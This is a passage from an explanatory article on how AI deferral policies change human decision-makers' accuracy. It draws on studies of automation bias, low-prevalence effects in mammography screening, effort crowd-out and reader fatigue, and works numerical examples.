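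The same people judged images from the same set, so the difference in their accuracy between messages is the regime effect. A developer whose records came from people who saw no message would underestimate their accuracy by 3.5 points if the new system mentioned the deferral, and overestimate it by about two points if the system showed only its prediction.

With only 1% of images deferred, a 3.5-point change in human accuracy on those images changes the whole system's accuracy by 0.035 points, but it greatly affects the value of deferral. On the 80 images, people beat the model by 8.4 points without a message and by 11.9 points when a message told them of the deferral. The model does better on the full set of 1,297 deferred images than on those 80, and a rough reweighting of the published averages reduces people's leads to about two and five points. The message would then more than double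 the value of deferral.

Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants inferred that the deferred images were difficult and concentrated harder, though the study did not record response times. If so, some of the gain may be specific to the experiment. Each participant saw the deferral message on half of the images and may have shifted attention to those images from the others. In a working system, people see only deferred images, so they would have no other images to take attention from. Hemmer and colleagues' participants also saw only deferred images and showed no clear gain from knowing that the images were deferred, although the margin of error allows for an effect as large as 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold across datasets or levels of expertise. Two experts on the Serengeti images did better when they knew of the deferral, but their results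 differed in other respects.

A deferral message can also change the kind of mistake people make. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Each clinician treated three patients unaided, then six with an AI that assessed each cause separately. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the AI withheld all its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician.

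On the decisions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians were right 62% of the time unaided and 50% when they saw its predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered only part of the loss. Clinicians who saw the deferral message were also significantly more likely than unaided clinicians to leave a condition untreated when it needed treatment. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though each had confirmed beforehand that it was not. The order of the cases could also have contributed, because the unaided ones always came first. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients, so a replay that counts every mistake equally could miss the most important change.

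### How rarity moves the decision threshold

Misses and false alarms also change when the proportion of positive cases changes, even if nobody tells the person that it has. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, measures separately how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily they answer yes.

Suppose each mammogram gives a radiologist an overall impression of suspicion, x. For normal scans, x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For scans with cancer, the curve has the same shape but its mean is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). A larger d′ means less overlap between the curves, so she can tell the scans apart more easily. She recalls the woman for more tests if x is above a threshold c. Her error rates are then

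miss rate = Φ(c − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Raising c increases misses and reduces false alarms, while d′ stays the same.

The best threshold depends on p, the proportion of scans with cancer, which is also called the prevalence. A recall is worthwhile when the probability of cancer times the cost of a miss exceeds the probability of no cancer times the cost of a false alarm. For the two bell curves, this gives

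c = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

The best threshold for recalling a woman is higher when cancer is rarer, so a radiologist's error rates can change with prevalence even if her ability to tell the scans apart (d′) stays the same. If d′ is 2 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold at a prevalence of 1% is 1.80, and she misses 42% of cancers and recalls 3.6% of healthy women. At a prevalence of 5%, the best threshold is 0.97, and she misses 15% of cancers and recalls 16.5% of healthy women.

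People seem to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), participants searched for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of displays. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes similar findings for radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards, and notes that the effect has been hard to reduce.

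A higher threshold is probably not the whole explanation. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, writes that people searching for rare targets also tend to give up sooner when they see nothing. Fleck and Mitroff proposed that many misses are motor errors, in which people get into the habit of pressing "absent" and press it too quickly. That explanation is less plausible for a radiologist who has to write a report.

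Rarity can also lead to more false alarms instead of more misses. In prevalence-induced concept change, people who see fewer examples of a category begin to count more borderline cases as members. A moderator who rarely sees a real threat, for example, might start to classify rude posts as threats. Cox asks whether feedback helps determine which effect occurs. This is relevant to deferral because a moderator may never learn whether a decision was right, and a radiologist may learn a biopsy result but not hear about a missed cancer until years later, if at all.

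Willis (2012) found that junior doctors' error rates in reading X-rays may change with prevalence, most plausibly because the doctors adjust their threshold based on previous results.

If doctors learn their threshold from recent cases, a new deferral policy would take time to have its full effect on their accuracy. In the first days after launch, a radiologist might still apply her old threshold, so her accuracy would match the records better than it would a few months later.

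### Breast screening in the clinic and the laboratory

Cancer screening is an extreme case of searching for rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that about three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, whereas half of the displays in a typical laboratory search contain a target.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where the prevalence was 50%.

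The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

A shift in the threshold alone does not fit these figures very well. The clinic results correspond to a d′ of about 1.4, at which readers who missed only 12% of cancers would raise false alarms on about 42% of normal scans, well above the 27% observed. The laboratory readers therefore seem to have been better at telling cancers from normal scans, perhaps because they searched more thoroughly, although 50 normal scans allow only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate.

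The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic. They could not separate prevalence from setting, because clinicians would notice at once if half their ordinary patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require thousands of normal scans.

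An earlier laboratory study by David Gur's group appeared to contradict the prevalence effect, because prevalence made no difference to the area under the readers' ROC curve. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold, and the area under it measures how well readers rank scans with cancer above normal ones. A reader who changes only her threshold moves along the same curve, so the area stays the same even if she misses many more cancers. In *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) returned to the data to examine the readers' confidence ratings. According to Evans and colleagues, Gur's group found that the ratings varied with prevalence in a way consistent with a shift in the threshold.

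A developer who measures human performance by the area under the curve could therefore miss a regime effect that a hospital would see, because the hospital's decisions about whom to recall depend on the threshold.

The same group compared the two settings directly in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008). Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had originally read in the clinic, this time as part of a set with an unusually high share of cancers. On average, they had performed better in the clinic, and their results there had varied less between radiologists.

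*The "laboratory" effect* seems to conflict with Evans and colleagues, whose readers found more cancers in the laboratory. The difference may be partly due to its measure, which counts both the cancers found and the healthy women correctly cleared, so a large rise in needless recalls could outweigh a fall in misses. Real responsibility for patients could also improve reading in the clinic. There was still little evidence when Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, looked for studies of how context affects the reading of medical images and found only 12.

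An offline estimate of deferral based on a special reading session rich in cancers could be biased in either direction. Radiologists may look better at finding cancer in the session than they are in daily screening, which would make the estimate too high, or they may look worse overall, which would make it too low. Clinic records avoid the artificial setting, but they reflect the prevalence of cancer in the workload before automation.

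### What happens when software removes the normal cases

A deferral policy often changes prevalence as a side effect. In Bondi and colleagues' system, about 30% of the raw images contained an animal, compared with 46% of the deferred images, because the model filtered out many empty images with high confidence.

Suppose a screening programme has 10,000 scans, of which 100 show cancer. The software clears 8,000 normal scans and defers the other 2,000, including all 100 cancers, to a radiologist. This raises the prevalence in her queue from 1% to 5%. If d′ and the costs are the same as before and she adjusts fully to the new prevalence, her results on the deferred scans change as follows.

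| On the same 2,000 scans | Old threshold, 1.80 | New threshold, 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, out of 100 | 42 | 15 |
| False alarms, out of 1,900 | 68 | 313 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 83.6% |
| Total cost, with a miss counted as 20 | 908 | 613 |

An offline evaluation would take the figures in the left-hand column from her records, so it would miss the change in her behaviour under the new policy. If it counted all mistakes equally, it would overestimate her accuracy by 11 points. But the new policy also leads her to find 27 more cancers, and when mistakes are weighted by the programme's own costs, the result is about a third better than the records predict.

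Real readers probably adjust less than this. The example also assumes that the remaining normal scans are no harder for the radiologist than those the software removed. If they look more like cancer, she will raise more false alarms at any threshold. That increase comes from the case mix, and it would also appear in her old readings of those scans.

Prevalence can also fall. If the software sent the 90 most obvious cancers straight for further tests, the radiologist's queue would contain ten cancers in 1,910 scans, or about 0.5%. Her threshold would tend to rise, and she would miss more of the remaining subtle cancers than we would predict from her records.

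A programme could try to keep prevalence high. Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways of helping people find rare targets in laboratory searches, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked: inserting bursts of trials with common targets and feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

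Raising the overall prevalence may not be enough to help people find unusual targets. Mitroff and Biggs studied a baggage-screening game in which 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. But if the rarity of each type matters, then even after the software raised the prevalence of cancer to 5%, a sign present in one cancer out of 50 would still appear in only 0.1% of the radiologist's scans.

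## How machine advice changes human judgement and effort

Many systems that defer a case to a person also provide a prediction, a score or a draft answer. A radiologist may receive a scan on which the software has already outlined a suspicious area, and the owner of a customer database may receive a proposed merge that needs only a click to approve. If the people whose decisions were logged had no such advice, they were doing a different task. With the advice, the radiologist has to judge the software as well as the scan, and she may search less thoroughly because the software has already checked the image.

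Automation bias means relying on a machine's output, or on its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to make errors of commission, when they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something that the machine failed to flag.

### Commission and omission in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, used a simple simulated flight to measure how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched a map and four gauges. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong instruction for another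 six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. But *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on the same experiment, shows that they did better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The unaided figure in the third row was calculated by subtraction.

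| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it worked and reduced them by about 0.52 per event when it failed. If the students had relied to the same extent on an aid that failed on more than about one event in five, they would have given fewer correct responses overall than with no aid. This is a concern for deferral because people mostly get advice on cases where the machine is weak.

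The students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable, so excessive faith in it does not explain the errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar gap between belief and behaviour among professional pilots. In a simulation, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although they later wrote that such a warning was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire. Skitka suggested that people take mental shortcuts and make less effort when they share responsibility, even with a computer.

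### Wrong advice in the clinic

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

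These gaps are larger than the regime effect a developer would want to know, because Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, and the right suggestions probably raised accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the researchers simulated the AI system, so the figures may not carry over to practice. But an error rate of 30% is plausible for deferred cases. In Bondi and colleagues' wildlife study, the model was wrong on 42% of the images it deferred.

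In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast-screening programme judged 60 mammograms without AI, then judged the same scans six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixated on those scans slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

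The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 scans without cancer that the AI flagged, the readers cleared 39% with its help, up from 21% without it. The AI displayed a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) shows a normal scan on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area unaided. Only two did so with the AI, whose highest score for the scan was 35%. The readers' threshold for recall may also have risen by the second round, which would help to explain the missed cancers too.

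AI support can narrow a radiologist's search without lowering sensitivity. In a 2025 study led by Jessie Gommers, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms. Their sensitivity was 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it, which the researchers considered comparable (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). With AI, the radiologists spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* (2025). This shift saves effort when the AI flags the right area, but it could lead radiologists to miss cancer elsewhere.

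Experience protects people in some studies but not in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. By contrast, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites older mammography research by Povyakalo and colleagues, who found that computer-aided detection raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points for the six best. Skilled readers may be harmed more when the software fails to mark a cancer, because they would have found more of those cancers unaided. An average across a team could hide both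 effects.

### Faulty advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in the use and limits of AI, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

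If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted the model, so the loss was presumably larger for doctors who read the flawed advice. As in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so the trial cannot show how far the doctors fell below their unaided level.

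In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions unaided, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% after they could revise their answers. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

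In the published counts, the physicians' accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the model was right and fell from 52% to 34% when it was wrong. At those rates, advice would improve accuracy if it was right more than about 53% of the time, much less than the 80% implied by the flight simulator. The physicians used the advice selectively, but the citations sometimes misled them. They abandoned 15 of 23 correct answers when they thought a source supported a wrong answer, compared with two of 25 when they saw no such support.

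The study had no control group, so some physicians may have improved just by thinking again. Other research also points to an average benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites 2026 reviews in which clinicians with a language model outperformed those without one on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied, and publication bias was a substantial risk.

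### Why a better machine can mean less effort

Checking a machine's work takes time, and a person may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. Effort crowd-out is a fall in the effort people put into a case because a machine has already assessed it. Let q be the probability that the machine is right, s the probability that a check finds and fixes an error, V the value of a correct decision to the person, and k the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile to the person when

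(1 − q) × s × V > k

A more accurate machine has a higher q, so there is less to gain from checking.

Suppose an employee reviews an agent's proposed merges of customer accounts. A check catches 80% of errors and never spoils a correct merge, but the employee thinks it is worth the effort only if it raises the chance of a correct merge by more than 0.1. If the agent is right 85% of the time, a check raises that chance by 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, so the employee checks, and 97% of merges end up correct. If the agent improves to 90%, a check raises it by only 0.08, so the employee stops checking and accuracy falls to 90%.

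The employee's choice is rational but bad for the company, because the employee does the work of checking while the company suffers most of the harm from a wrong merge. If the employee valued correct merges a little over 25% more, they would check the better agent's work too, and accuracy would reach 98%.

Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans developed a formal model in which an organisation chooses how good its AI should be and whether the AI or a person has the final say. In the model, people make more effort when it can change the decision, so the organisation may prefer to leave a person in charge even if the AI decides better. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) explains the model in words.

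The model has four types of AI. When the AI has the final say, a nearly perfect "replacement" AI needs no human effort, while an "unreliable" AI makes enough mistakes to keep people alert and correcting it. When the person has the final say, an "augmentation" AI helps without removing the motivation to work. An "antagonistic" AI makes recommendations that the person dislikes, so the person must work to justify a different choice. For example, a manager who prefers applicants like themselves might read every application to argue against an unbiased AI's ranking.

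A less accurate machine can therefore produce a more accurate team if the extra human effort more than makes up for the machine's extra mistakes. In the merging example, an agent that is right 85% of the time leads to better results than any agent between 88% and 97%. This assumes that effort can fix many of the machine's errors and that the organisation has no cheaper way to encourage that effort.

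Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested a similar prediction in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. Some worked alone, while others had recommendations from an AI that was right either 75% or 85% of the time. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, were more likely to accept its choice automatically, and were less accurate than those with the worse AI. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects.

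The evidence on effort is stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Using results from Dell'Acqua's study, Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration: is it better when the human is asleep at the wheel?*, calculated that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. A measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence showed a clearer difference, but it only just reached statistical significance after Dell'Acqua added some controls. The recruiters also read different descriptions of the two systems, such as "performing well" and "performing very well", which may have contributed to the difference. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

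By his figures, recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, over ten points more often than they were. They seem to have put in less effort and still overruled the AI too often, which complicates the idea that they relied on it too much.

People may have a reason to work harder under a deferral policy. If they know that the machine defers the cases that are difficult for it, they should expect its advice on those cases to be less reliable, so checking that advice is more worthwhile. This fits Bondi and colleagues' finding that people judged images more accurately when a message mentioned the deferral.

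### Too little weight on good advice

People also underuse advice that would help them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*) gave professional radiologists AI predictions in some cases and contextual information, such as the patient's history, in others. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

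Radiologists show a similar reluctance in actual screening. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a trial with 54,991 women, in which radiologists discussed every flagged mammogram before deciding whom to recall. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist. Applying a stricter standard to the AI's flags would by itself raise the 22% figure. But per 1,000 women flagged, the radiologists also found more cancers from the AI's flags (about ten, compared with five from the single radiologist's), despite recalling far fewer women.

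Doctors can also fail to benefit from a language model that outperforms them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of 50 physicians. Those with access to a model scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

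### Counting the same evidence twice

An example shows why it matters whether advice contains new information. Suppose a shadow on a scan favours cancer by three to one, while the patient's history, which the software does not have access to, favours no cancer by five to one. Starting from even odds, a radiologist who combines the two gets odds of 3 to 5, or a 38% chance of cancer. From the same shadow, the software reports a 75% chance, or odds of three to one. The report adds no new information because she has already counted the shadow, so her estimate should stay at 38%. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by three again and gets 9 to 5, or a 64% chance.

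Giving the advice too little weight would partly correct this mistake. If she gave the report half its proper weight, multiplying the odds by the square root of three, she would arrive at about 51%. But if the software had found independent evidence that she could not see, the right answer would be 64%, and 51% would be too low. The two mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues identified can therefore offset each other when the evidence overlaps, but when the evidence is new, the error comes from underweighting alone.

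*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who double-count in this way. When the overlap is small, people benefit from advice despite the mistake. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, but a strong enough AI improves them. When it is large, the best arrangement is always the person alone or the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiment that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, the best design gives each case to either a radiologist or the AI, but rarely to a radiologist with AI help. This conclusion, which they kept in a revised version dated August 2026, favours deferral without advice.

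Overlap also limits what a second judgement can add when nobody double-counts. Suppose a machine and a radiologist are each wrong on 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of c, the figure is

share of cases where both are wrong = 0.04 + 0.16c

The radiologist can correct the machine only where the machine is wrong and she is right. The share of such cases is 0.20 minus the share where both are wrong, or 0.16 × (1 − c), where c is the correlation between their errors. A perfect system for choosing between them could therefore add 16 percentage points to the machine's accuracy if their errors were independent, 8 if the correlation were 0.5, and nothing if they always failed together.

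Old records can show how often two independent readings failed on the same cases, but advice can make these shared errors more common. In Taib and colleagues' study, readers missed a median of 29% of the cancers that the AI missed when they worked unaided, and a median of 61% when they used the AI.

### Effects on an offline estimate

The effect of advice on deferral value depends on how often people change their answers to match the machine's. Let a be the person's unaided accuracy on the deferred cases and b the machine's. When only the machine is right, the person switches to its answer with probability u. When only the person is right, they switch with probability w. Their accuracy with advice is then

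a + u × P(only the machine is right) − w × P(only the person is right)

If people switch equally often in both situations, so that u = w, this simplifies to a − w × (a − b), because the difference between the two probabilities is b − a. The deferral value is then (1 − w) times the offline estimate, regardless of how the person's and machine's errors are correlated. In the earlier example, the person's logged accuracy on the 200 deferred cases was 80%, the machine's was 60%, and the estimated gain was 4 points. If people adopt the machine's answer in 40% of disagreements, their accuracy falls to 72% and the gain to 2.4 points. If they always adopt it, deferral adds nothing.

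People who use advice more selectively can be either more or less accurate than their records suggest. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians switched to the model's answer in 64% of the cases where only the model was right and 35% of the cases where only the physician was right. If the person in the worked example switched at these rates and the errors were independent, their accuracy would fall from 80% to about 76%, and the true gain would be 3.3 points instead of the offline estimate of 4. If the machine were right on 75% of the deferred cases instead of 60%, advice would raise the person's accuracy to about 83%, and the true gain would be 1.5 points instead of the offline estimate of 1.0.

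These calculations assume that people still form their own opinions as carefully as before. If effort crowd-out makes them less careful, a falls, so the offline estimate is more likely to be too high. Omission errors have a similar effect if people look only where the machine has placed a mark.

For someone who ignores advice, u = w = 0, and records from unaided work remain accurate in this respect. An estimate can still be wrong if a developer statistically combines the logged human answers with the machine's predictions and reports the accuracy of the combination. A statistical model can give each source its proper weight, but the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did not, so the estimate would overstate what a real team achieves.

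The error can also reverse direction if the logs come from people who had advice and the new policy defers cases to people without giving them any. A hospital using such logs would underestimate how well its radiologists read deferred scans unaided if its old software had led them to miss cancers, and overestimate it if the software had helped them.

### Reducing the two errors

One remedy is to withhold the machine's answer until the person has recorded their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests similar measures on language models, cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance among people. Pesapane, a breast radiologist, recommends it as the cheapest available protection in the commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026). But the protection is far from complete. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues all answered first,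 and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct initial answers when the model was wrong.

Training has had mixed results. A later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared one-person and two-person crews. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and pairs did no better than individuals. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still lost 14 points. Training may make people more sceptical of the advice they receive, but it helps less when the machine gives no advice.

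Whether explanations help is similarly uncertain. *AI Consilium* summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the harm. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports that heatmaps cut the rate at which six radiologists followed wrong advice from 36% to about 17%. However, the radiologists always used the heatmaps last, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, so they may have become more wary of the AI by then. *Trusting the Tool* cites research suggesting that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out.

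Making corrections easier may be more promising, because it lowers k in the effort model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. Holding people accountable changes V instead, and Dratsch suggested it for radiologists in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

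Measures that make people less receptive to all advice also reduce the benefit they get from accurate advice. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that more experienced professionals relied less on AI, and it warns that they may also miss accurate advice. A measure that halved both u and w would halve the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from right advice, so it would help only where the harm exceeds the benefit.

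*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers a person a set of possible answers during a conversation and limits two kinds of error separately. One limit restricts how often the set omits a correct answer the person already had, and the other restricts how often it fails to supply a correct answer the person lacked. Each reply can change what the person does next, so the system cannot be calibrated from old records and instead adjusts as it learns the true answers. In tests that included crowd workers solving picture puzzles, tightening or loosening the limits changed the accuracy of the final answers in the expected direction.

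Asking for the person's answer first also helps with evaluation. It lets the developer measure how accurate people are under the new policy before they see the machine's advice, on the cases that the policy defers. This accuracy may still be lower than that of someone working without AI, because a person who expects to see the machine's answer a few seconds later has less reason to work hard.

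## How workload and fatigue change human accuracy

A deferral policy determines how many cases a person gets, their order and their difficulty. If any of these affects how well the person works, the policy partly determines the accuracy it relies on. Sending a radiologist fewer scans might leave her less tired than she was when her records were made, although too little work can dull her attention. Sending her only the hardest scans might tire her sooner.

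### Accuracy over the working day

Mou and colleagues, who designed a deferral method for people whose accuracy drifts, cite a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists read test sets of mammograms at workshops. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 82.7% between 8 and 10 a.m. and 71.7% between 10 a.m. and noon.

That gap does not show that the radiologists tired during the morning. Each of the 197 assessments apparently came from a different radiologist, so the study compared different people at different hours. Specificity was 81.4% in the middle of the afternoon and 74.0% late in the afternoon, which might reflect a lunch break or differences between the groups. Time of day had no clear effect on the share of cancers found. A third of the test cases showed cancer, far more than in screening, and no patient's care depended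 on the answers.

Hospital records link errors more directly to long hours and heavy workloads. *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of 8,062 images read by ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. In the last two hours of a shift, 2% of the trainees' first readings differed from the final reading in a way that could affect the patient, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. Hanna and colleagues examined 2.9 million readings and found more of these major discrepancies on longer shifts and under heavier workloads.

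If heavy workloads caused those errors, a policy that reduced the workload would make people more accurate than their records predict. But busy shifts may also bring sicker patients and more complicated images, and neither study changed anyone's workload experimentally.

The time of day can also have very little effect. *The "Hungry Judge" Effect on Prostate MRI Reporting* (Becker, Woo and colleagues, 2024) examined 35,004 readings by 26 radiologists. On a five-point scale, the average suspicion score rose by 0.005 points per hour, or about 0.05 points over a ten-hour day.

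### Long sessions in breast screening

The largest study of fatigue within a session found that mammogram readers made fewer mistakes as the session went on. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used data from about 1.07 million women in the English screening programme, whose mammograms 360 experts had read at their own pace. If the experts had shown a vigilance decrement, meaning that people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, they would have missed more cancers later in a session.

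Over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the experts found about the same share of cancers throughout. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case and 3.24% at the 200th, mostly because they recalled fewer healthy women. Their time per case also fell, from 74 seconds to 55.

The data came from a trial in which the second expert read each batch in the opposite order from the first for about half of the women. Both experts recalled fewer women as the session went on, so the decline was not caused by healthier women coming later in the batch. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found the same trend when they compared sessions of similar length. They think the experts became less willing to recall women rather than better at telling cancers from normal scans. A short break partly reversed the decline. At the start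 of a working day, after at least eight hours away, the recall rate was back up to about 5%.

The results may not apply to someone who cannot choose when to stop. The English experts could take a break when they felt tired, but a deferral system that sends a case every minute might not allow breaks.

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, found a less favourable pattern in 2.9 million readings by 148 Norwegian radiologists. Between the 10th and 150th case in a batch, specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%, but sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 85.9%. The study counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had caught it, so the true sensitivity was probably lower throughout. For every 1,000 readings late in a batch, the radiologists gave about 11 fewer false alarms and missed roughly 0.1 more cancers. The later readings were better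 overall even if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier screening example.

These findings imply that a lighter workload could make a radiologist less accurate. Interpolating between the published recall rates in the English data gives an average of roughly 4.3% for sessions of 40 cases and 3.7% for sessions of 200. If a deferral policy cut her sessions from 200 cases to 40, she might recall about six more women per 1,000, nearly all of them healthy, and find no more cancers. An offline estimate based on the long sessions would then overstate her accuracy. This would not happen if she still read 200 cases per session but had fewer sessions a week.

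### Evidence on fewer cases and harder cases

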